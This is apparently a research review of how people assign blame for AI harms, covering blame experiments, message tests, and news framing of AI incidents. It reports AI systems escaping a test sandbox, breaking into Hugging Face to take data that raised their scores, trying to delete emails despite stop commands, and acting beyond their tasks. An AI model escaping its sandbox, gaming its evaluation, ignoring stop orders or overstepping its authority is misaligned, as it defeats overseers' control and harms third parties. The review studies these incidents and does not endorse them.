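The first row describes misuse and the next two describe misalignment, and participants easily told them apart. When the AI chose the crime, they blamed the AI more than the user. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can only imagine a human villain, and it is consistent with the polls in which many people fear both misuse and misalignment.

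Still, humans got more blame for the same conduct. A person who chose to hack the bank scored 94, and an AI that did so scored 74. The gap was wider when they followed an order, with 87 for the person and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a person can refuse an order, whereas an AI seems to have little choice. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly proposes that responsibility in such teams shifts to the humans because the AI's role seems to limit its autonomy. But more autonomy did not always bring more blame, as an AI that chose its own goal scored no higher than one that chose only the means.

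The 49 points for the user in the third row are the most surprising number in the table. He had only told the AI about his political ideas and his hope of raising money for a campaign, and the AI did the rest. Some participants may have given him points only because the survey asked about him, but people seem to find a fair amount of fault with whichever human is nearby.

In another experiment, the story also included the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants in the first version rated the developer about as much a cause of the hack as the malicious user, while those in the second rated it about as much a cause as the AI. Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI.

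From the chairman story, we would expect harsher judgement of the developer that knew. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in how much cause or blame people assigned to the two developers. The user's request also differed between the versions, so the test is not clean, but the result is a reason to be careful about applying the side-effect effect to AI companies.

### When the machine cannot take the blame

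Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied whom people blame when they can no longer blame the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases of unintentional harm, including a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting a company's files "without checking with anyone first".

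The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had assigned 10 percent to the victim of the leaked manuscript, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's to 30.

That juror was unusual in taking blame off the company, but the company rarely took on all of the AI's share. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the user. This is partly because the remaining shares have to add up to 100 again. If they all grow in proportion, the victim and the user gain a little even though the juror hasn't changed their relative fault. In 26 of 95 answers, they gained more than that. Every juror got the instruction, so some of the movement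 may also come from jurors changing their minds on a second look.

The tool argument also rules out the machine as a culprit. If people respond as these jurors did, those who accept the argument would shift some of their blame to the user, even when the user meant no harm. This is an extrapolation, because the jurors heard a legal rule and nobody tried to persuade them that AI is only a tool.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors who saw more of a mind in AI were more likely to blame the AI in the case. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, both too small to distinguish from zero. The questions were about the AI systems that jurors use in daily life, and jurors may have pictured the one in the case differently. Still, the result weakens the explanation that people blame machines because they see minds in them.

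Participants in both experiments learned what had happened before they answered questions about blame. Carro and Lagnado's stories even stated that investigators had confirmed the hack, and the story in the second row of the table said that the AI "took the initiative". The cause of a real incident can stay unclear for months, as it did when Anthropic revised its account of its own models' break-ins. The reduction to misuse depends on what people imagine in the meantime, or when they think about dangers that have not happened yet. Neither experiment tested whether a criminal is the first thing that comes to mind, as the older findings might suggest, or whether picturing a criminal leads people to dismiss the other risks.

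The Waso survey came closer to a fair test. Few people in it imagined malicious use, but most of its scenarios asked them to picture themselves as the user. A fairer test would describe a hospital whose computers failed after an AI agent got into the network, then ask people what they thought had happened, without telling them the cause.

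## What focus groups and message experiments found

Most researchers who test messages about AI danger want to know which ones persuade people. They give participants a story or a slogan and measure the response, so their studies reveal little about what people imagine when nobody has told them the cause of a harm. But the studies do provide some evidence on whether people can believe that an AI system could cause serious damage without a criminal behind it, and on whether hearing about one danger makes people care less about another.

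### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

Engagious, a research firm that runs monthly focus groups of American swing voters with Sago and Axios, tested messages about AI risk in two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about each part.

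According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face, and it reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The July groups had treated catastrophic risks as conjecture, but the August groups found them plausible.

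Booth (2026) described the attack in the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, then broke in and took information that helped them score higher.

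Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. There was no human hacker to catch. Defenders of the tool argument can reply that people had left a way out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Still, nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the story is useful to campaigners who want to explain harm by AI itself.

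It is less clear that the story made people fear AI itself. The script then described three future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. Engagious reports that these problems became more believable as a group but gives no separate results for each. Someone who learns that AI agents can break into a company on their own might reasonably become more afraid of what criminals could do with such agents.

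Other parts of the script also changed, which could explain some of the difference. The July script included the claim that AI makes people dumber, which did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it had made *them* dumber. The August script said that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, though Engagious suspects that the script prompted them. The rounds were also at least two weeks apart, while AI incidents were in the news, but news coverage probably explains little of the difference because most participants had not heard even of the Hugging Face attack.

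Engagious does not state how many people took part, what the dial scores were or who paid for the research. The firm wanted a persuasive case for safety rules and tested it against a "techno-optimistic" script that it describes as full of weak arguments, so the client probably favours regulation. The finding may still be right, but outsiders cannot check how large a "sizable" effect was. Focus groups are also better at showing why a message fails than at measuring how many people it would persuade.

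The July participants supported all six measures in the script, from government testing of AI systems to export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This result matters more for policy than the Hugging Face story because, if it holds for the wider public, voters who think only of bad actors may still support rules that would also restrain a misaligned system. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation." They were also more worried than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States.

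### Jobs, children and extinction

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

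This is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people choose it as best, minus the number of times they choose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appears. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often. Each participant saw 60 messages (15 × 4), so each of the 18 came up about three times per person and about 3,500 times overall, which is enough to rank them fairly reliably.

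Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores were the most consistent of any theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

The two most successful themes, jobs and children, do not need a bad actor. An employer who replaces a clerk with software is not misusing it. When Trippenbach's focus groups talked about children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had led to news coverage about chatbots. This suggests that a message about AI can move people without a criminal in it. People may still want a culprit, since some participants in the team's wider research blamed "tech bros" who see only money.

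Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to misuse, did better than messages about existential risk. They appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which resembles the concern about China among conservatives in the Engagious groups. Messages about bad actors may therefore appeal particularly to the American right, but two loosely similar results are weak evidence for that.

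Like a forced-choice poll question, MaxDiff measures only relative strength, so one of the 18 messages would come first even if all were useless. The study also had no comparison group that saw no messages, and it asked people what would make them act but didn't observe whether they did. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-scoring theme might therefore be a poor way to get people to contact their representatives.

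Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies the groups most likely to act on AI risk, and they accept that the catastrophic risks are real. They had an interest in finding an effective message, but no obvious interest in finding that messages about extinction don't work.

### Why extinction might be a poor message

They propose three psychological barriers. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to *terror management theory*, such reminders cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. On this account, people notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it.

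Another barrier is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it reaches eight times its starting level after a year. A person who expects the same increase every year would predict 22 times the starting level after three years, but the true figure is 512. That person will think scenarios of very fast AI improvement are unrealistic, even if they accept every fact in them.

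The last is the *self-reference effect*, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people also engage with such information more readily. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films supply some images of one, but they also make the subject feel like entertainment.

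The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they operate for AI. Their results fit some of the barriers better than others. If reminders of death were the main problem, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed as badly as those about extinction, and the deaths of two teenagers should have put people off. Exponential growth bias could make people doubt a forecast about the speed of AI progress, but it has less to do with whether they believe a system would do something its makers did not intend. The self-reference effect best explains why messages about jobs and children succeeded.

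A simpler explanation is that many people do not find extinction by AI plausible. The Engagious groups are some evidence for this, since a real case apparently helped where the word of three executives had not. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to the same idea in discussing *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities and millions of people remembered the Second World War. By that reasoning, their ranking could change as AI incidents accumulate, and they ran their survey nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

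A British trial had similar results on extinction but different ones on jobs. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes a plan by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, to compare harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, reports what the organisation found in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

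Random assignment makes this a better test than MaxDiff of a text's effect on readers. However, the top item scores exactly 100, so the index has probably been rescaled. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act, or even that the extinction text had a seventh of the top text's effect. The forum post also compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a Pennsylvania data centre, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison adds little to the trial, because signing a petition is much easier than going to a march and people who live near a data centre have a direct reason to object to it.

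### Whether one fear crowds out another

Critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

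Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

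The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
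| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 had been false, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm. In the first study, they also made people think it more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of a distraction. The best support for the critics is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which would easily have been significant without the correction and only just missed significance with it (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). But when Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 people the same question in the third study, they found no such fall. They therefore conclude that there is no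 consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair but slightly weaker than the claim in their title.

The experiments are good evidence that people who read headlines about existential risk from AI remain about as worried about its present harms as they were before. But the experiments did not test legislators, who have less time to divide among different risks.

Reducing AI danger to misuse raises the opposite worry about distraction, that stories about bad actors make people forget about systems that do harm unprompted. The article does not settle this, because its "immediate risks" mix deepfake pornography and misinformation with biased decisions and lost jobs. Even if those headlines had reduced concern about existential risk, nobody could tell whether the bad actors in them were the reason. The second experiment also asked about support for AI governance, but the article's main results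 concern only capability, likelihood and impact.

### Human-like wording and responsibility

Phrases such as "AI decides" and "going rogue" have drawn complaints that they hide the people responsible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording of this kind changes what readers think. ("Anthropomorphic" means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human.)

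Researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and gave each a seven- or eight-page packet of excerpts from published articles. Some packets were about large language models and others about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Netflix or Amazon. The packets on each topic came in two versions with the same substance. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said the same of "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet, which warned of catastrophic risks and compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

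All participants answered questions before and after reading. For the questions on responsibility, they read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet.

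The team analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*. An ordinary significance test can give evidence that a text had an effect, but if it finds none, the reader cannot tell whether the text did nothing or the study was too small. A Bayes factor is the probability of getting these data if the text has an effect, divided by the probability of getting them if it has none. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect, and a factor of one-tenth means the reverse. Researchers usually treat anything between one-third and 3 as inconclusive.

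To get the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the data, one multiplies the earlier odds by the Bayes factor. The probability that the hypothesis is true therefore depends on how plausible it was beforehand as well as on the Bayes factor. If a reader starts out thinking an effect and no effect equally likely, and the data are 4.83 times as likely if there is no effect, the odds become 4.83 to 1 for no effect, a probability of about 83 percent. A reader who began by thinking an effect four times as likely as no effect would end up close to undecided.

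When Hou and colleagues pooled the data on the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including how much responsibility people assigned to the user, the developer and the AI. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker. It favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

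This is limited evidence against the claim that human-like wording lets companies escape blame. The packets neutrally explained how a technology works and did not report an incident, so the experiment cannot show whether people would blame different parties for the same break-in if they read "the agent went rogue" instead of "the company left a connection open". Hou and colleagues also point out that people may see such language every day for years, and that a single session cannot measure the effect of that exposure.

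The Doomsday packet had a much larger effect on some answers. People became more negative about AI's impact on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (about 37). Yet the evidence favoured little or no change in how responsible they held the user (by a factor of 4.83) or the developer (3.27). So a text can make readers more pessimistic about AI without changing how responsible they hold the user or developer.

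The results for the AI itself were inconclusive. Each person ranked the three parties from 1 to 3, so the average ranks always add up to 6, and the AI's average can't change unless the user's or the developer's does. The packet also produced no conclusive change in whether people thought humans could lose control of AI, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe. But with only 97 readers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

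The apparent fall in confidence in safety testing, one of the two clear results, is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The surveys before and after the packet asked different questions about safety testing, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to attract more sceptical answers, confidence would seem to fall even if the packet had no effect. This problem does not affect the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions. It also does not affect the result on AI's overall impact, which came from a single question.

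### The test that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a story about misuse or one about misalignment and compared their support for policies. Some studies come close, including *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which told some participants about campaigns that use AI to deceive voters, a clear case of misuse. Of these participants, 38 percent supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29 percent of the control group. The informed group was also more in favour of putting safety before innovation. A second experiment found that information about deception increased support for a halt.

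That result does not fit well with the theory that framing AI danger as misuse leads people to favor remedies aimed at misuse. The readers were given a human culprit, yet more of them wanted to stop the technology altogether, which would affect every developer and honest user. But no group read about misalignment, so it is unclear whether a story without a human culprit would have raised support more, less or by the same amount.

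*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has the opposite gap. Some of its participants read that officials might be unable to assess or contest an AI system's decisions on tax, welfare or bail, which involves a loss of human control but no bad actor. The researchers measured people's sense of control, their trust in government and their willingness to let AI do the work, but not their support for safety laws. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied features of the regulation, such as whether governments or companies had developed it, but not the danger.

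A direct test could use two of the hospital stories. One group would read about the criminal who ordered the attack, another about the security company's agent that knowingly overstepped its task, and a third would read both stories. A fourth group would read only that the hospital's records failed after an agent got into its network, and its members would say what they thought had happened before seeing any other questions. A fifth group would read an unrelated article as a baseline.

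The stories would have to match in everything except the cause. If the criminal's attack closed the hospital for a week and the security company's agent closed it for an hour, people might respond to the difference in damage. If only one story mentioned a careless developer, they might respond to the carelessness. Researchers would also need several versions of each story, set in banks or power stations as well as hospitals, so that the result did not depend on one vivid detail.

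Everyone would then rate the same policies. Some would target misuse, such as identity checks for users and longer sentences for hackers, and others would target misalignment, such as pre-release tests for unintended behaviour. Because the Engagious groups supported everything they heard, participants should also have to divide a fixed budget between the policies, which would show what they would give up.

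If the misuse story makes people neglect misalignment, its readers should support the misalignment policies less than the baseline group does. If they support those policies as much as the baseline group and differ only in wanting more identity checks, the story has changed their priorities without making them neglect misalignment. Support for all the policies might also rise, and there is a hint of this in the election study. In that case, stories about criminals could help pass laws against harms that don't involve criminals.

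Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If half the public supports a policy at baseline, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 8,000 across all five, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that across their three studies. With 97 people in each group, the number who read the Doomsday packet, researchers would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 20 points.

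## How news reports assign an AI harm to a person

News readers get whatever account a reporter could put together before the deadline, which depends on who was ready to talk. After a suspected hack, the sources are usually the police, the affected company and security firms, all of which have reasons to talk about an attacker. Police look for suspects, security firms sell protection, and a company looks better as the victim of a skilled enemy than as the owner of badly protected systems. They may also be right that there was an attacker. But in the five days before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, reporters had no way to tell that there was no human hacker.

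### Three accounts of one theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI dates the theft to about 29 October and publicly blamed North Korea on 31 October. ABC News published *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) the same day. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, in Newsweek, also opened with the accusation.

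The FBI told reporters who it blamed for the theft. It also published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to block them, according to Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Radcliffe reported that, according to US agencies, such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons. Together these details supply all four parts of a frame in Entman's sense. Radcliffe's article also mentions an engineer's compromised laptop, but only after the FBI's account.

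Naming a suspect also leads to further news stories. On 12 November officials announced that they had seized or restrained $1.2 billion of the money, and Greig covered this in another story, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). A weakness in a company's own software will probably lead to fewer stories, if the company discloses it at all.

A Futurism report from November describes Binance's own investigation of the theft, which found that the attackers had prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) quotes Ori Segal, a security executive, who pointed out that the tool was Binance's own. Segal thought that the other steps needed no AI, and that the theft was new because the victim had AI.

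Fox Business and The Next Web selected other causes in their headlines: *North Korea responsible for $6 billion Binance cryptocurrency hack, FBI says* (Sinkewicz, 2026) and *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026).

| Report | Subject of the headline | Role of AI | Remedy the account points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkewicz, Fox Business | North Korea | None in the headline or summary | Sanctions, blocked accounts |
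| Constantin, The Next Web | North Korean hackers | The attackers' tool | Better detection of AI-assisted deception |
| The Jerusalem Post | The hack itself | The victim's weak point | Tighter limits on a company's own AI tools |

Constantin's headline makes a stronger claim than its summary, which says only that security experts *believe* North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That describes the hackers' usual methods, so it is weak evidence about this theft. Segal is also not a neutral source, since security executives benefit when companies worry about their AI tools.

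All three accounts could be true. North Korea could have stolen the money, used AI to choose whom to deceive, and hijacked Binance's tool. But only Segal warns other companies about a weakness they may share. The theft is a poor test of whether news reports hide misalignment, because people did steal the money. Reports that leave AI out do not reduce AI risk to misuse either, since they treat the theft as an ordinary crime.

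Police and prosecutors dominate stories like this one, but not AI news in general. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 newspaper articles from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, published between November 2020 and November 2022. Coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists put forward 62.6 percent, business 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent, while the military and the courts put forward very few. An automated count put politicians first, at 32.8 percent, because it included people who appeared in an article without interpreting AI. The articles all predate ChatGPT, and few can have been about break-ins by AI agents.

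### The subject of the sentence

For most incidents, a headline writer can choose among several subjects. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. In one title, "scammers" used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money for a fake vet's bill. In another, an AI agent tried to delete a Meta manager's emails despite commands to stop. The police are the subject of a third title, about an innocent man who was handcuffed because a face-recognition system allegedly produced a false match.

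Other titles are less predictable. The one about a mass shooting at Florida State University begins with ChatGPT, which allegedly helped with the planning, although a person fired the gun. In the title about an unmanned US Navy vessel that capsized a support boat after an "inadvertent command", the vessel is the subject, and the title leaves out who sent the command. These titles come from a database of AI incidents, where there is a reason to put the AI product first. Still, they show that the grammatical subject is a poor guide to who intended what.

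Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied the same choice in 1,682 headlines from ten American and European newspapers, published between June 2022 and May 2023. They used software to find headlines in which AI acted, then sorted the verbs by hand into human and non-human actions. They combined these with other features, such as question marks and references to the future, into an index of "AI anxiety". After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the index rose by 61 percent in regional newspapers, largely because more headlines had AI acting, often in human-like ways, and mentioned dangers. In national newspapers it fell by 7 percent.

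Sanguinetti and Palomo's index cannot separate fear of misuse from fear of AI itself. One of its components counts a headline as negative if it presents AI either as able to escape human control or as something people can use to kill or deceive. They also treat the idea that AI is autonomous as a misconception, which was easier to defend in 2023. A 2026 headline about an AI agent breaking into a company could raise the score and still be accurate.

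### One event at a time

In his 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished between *episodic* and *thematic* news frames. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) summarises episodic frames as focusing on specific cases or events and thematic frames as focusing on the broader context. In Iyengar's experiments, people who saw a television report about an individual poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while those who saw a report about wider trends tended to hold society or government responsible. The effect varied by issue, and he did not study AI.

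Reports of AI incidents are nearly always episodic, simply because an incident is an event. The drawback is that a cause common to many incidents can be invisible in each of them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents involving AI agents, gives an idea of what gets lost:

| Period | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 | 13 |
| January to October 2026 | 59 | 77 |

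Incidents without an attacker grew from about a fifth of the total to more than half. The catalogue lists "unchecked authority" as the root cause of 27 of the 199 incidents, meaning that an agent could take a serious step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. For example, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. Someone who read about one such case might blame a careless company or a strange piece of software, but reading about all 27 would be more likely to make them ask why nobody had built in an approval step.

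Attackers are even rarer among the 72 incidents that happened in the wild, 62 of which had no attacker. The catalogue has 109 incidents with an attacker, so 99 of them must have happened elsewhere, presumably in researchers' tests and demonstrations. However, the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody made public, and companies may have become more willing to report their agents' errors in 2026.

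### What AI news covers

Studies of AI news as a whole suggest that misuse is prominent but that other harms are reported too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned harm from AI. A language model summarised the harms and sorted them into seven categories, and its choices closely matched those of human coders on a test sample of 300. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of three categories. One article could count towards several.

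| Country | Malicious actors and misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% | 24.2% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% | 20.2% |

Misuse was the most common category in four of the six countries, but it did not reach 40 percent in any of them. Failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 21.4 percent of Israeli articles and 20.0 percent of American ones, and less often elsewhere. This category includes both ordinary malfunctions and AI escaping human control. In the United States, left-leaning outlets tended to write about the malfunctions, such as weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control.

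The study does not report how many articles mentioned only misuse, so we can't measure how often the coverage reduced AI danger to misuse. In the American figures, the five largest categories add up to 128 percent, so the average article mentioned at least 1.28 kinds of harm. Some articles must therefore have covered more than one kind, but we can't tell whether the ones about misuse did.

For many right-leaning and left-leaning news outlets, the people who misuse AI are political opponents rather than criminals. Right-leaning American outlets covered misuse most, in 43.1 percent of their articles, and some of them meant government efforts to "make AI woke". Left-leaning outlets covered it in 36.2 percent of theirs and worried about people using AI to spread far-right views. Very few of their articles mentioned terrorists seeking biological weapons.

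The same team's larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Economic harm appeared in 25.3 percent, misuse for deception or manipulation in 18.5 percent, and existential risk, which included misalignment and loss of control, in 7.2 percent. The actual gap between misuse and existential risk is probably larger, because the researchers counted AI-generated child abuse material and help with weapons under another heading. They also left technical failures out of the results because the language model they used could not classify them reliably enough. Both studies drew on the same news archive for the same period, so the larger one does not independently confirm the smaller.

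Some research counts against the idea that newspapers mostly blame individuals. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found more critical and nuanced coverage than earlier accounts assumed. But both studies cover elite newspapers, whose long articles about generative AI may have little in common with a wire story about a hack.

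### Outages without a suspect

Within about a week in November 2026, Microsoft's email, Chase's banking app and United Airlines all had outages, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Reporters had to explain these failures with nobody to blame. Whittaker (2026), a cybersecurity journalist, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that one of the first questions about any big outage is "is it cyber?" and that the answer is almost always no. Microsoft blamed three errors of its own, the FAA's trouble began when someone replaced a router, and Chase had a software bug.

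Whittaker thinks one large outage makes people alert to the next, so even small failures become news. An earlier Microsoft outage, in September, lasted longer but got much less attention. If Whittaker is right, the coverage partly created both the apparent wave of outages and the demand for a single explanation.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), reported that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that bad actors had caused them. The article was more careful than its headline, in which many readers will have seen an AI harm. It gave AI an indirect role. AI tools find software flaws, organisations rush to fix them before hackers can exploit them, and the hurried fixes can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the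 National Security Agency to this sort of patching. That would be a structural risk, because neither a criminal nor a misbehaving AI system would have directly caused the outage.

On 19 November, the AP's opening paragraph listed email failures, banking delays and grounded aircraft. By 25 November, it also listed a cyberattack on the CIA. The addition was accurate, but it put an attack among several accidents, and anyone who stopped reading there could easily conclude that hackers had caused them all.

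Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed executives who cut staff and rely on AI to write code. Officials had found no sign of an attacker or a direct link between the outages, but Allen was describing conditions that many organisations share, as a thematic story does. The two accounts therefore conflict less than the title suggests. Whittaker also mentions the loss of experienced staff, but puts more weight on decades of neglected computer systems. In the FAA's case, at least, a botched router replacement fits neglect and lost experience better than it fits AI-written code.

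### When the AI is the villain

Much of the coverage does not blame a person. Futurism illustrated Landymore's report on Americans' fear of AI with a skull and filed it under "Doom and Gloom". When AI agents broke into real companies during tests, one headline described Claude breaking "out of its cage", and TIME's described OpenAI losing control of a model. By contrast, TechRadar illustrated Fadilpašić (2026), *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*, with a hooded hacker and a North Korean flag.

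So news reports do not consistently reduce AI risk to misuse. They seem to blame a criminal when there is one and the AI when there isn't. Causes such as an out-of-date list of addresses or a missing approval step fit neither kind of story. This conclusion is tentative, because a few contrasting headlines are not enough to establish how often reports blame each one, and the large content analyses stop in October 2024, well before the agent incidents of 2026.

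### From the news into the data

Incident databases cannot provide an independent check on these news reports. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both consist mainly of news articles, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. Editors' interests can also shape a database. Atherton's list for mid-2026 contains a cluster of political deepfakes from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some election reports and looked for earlier ones.

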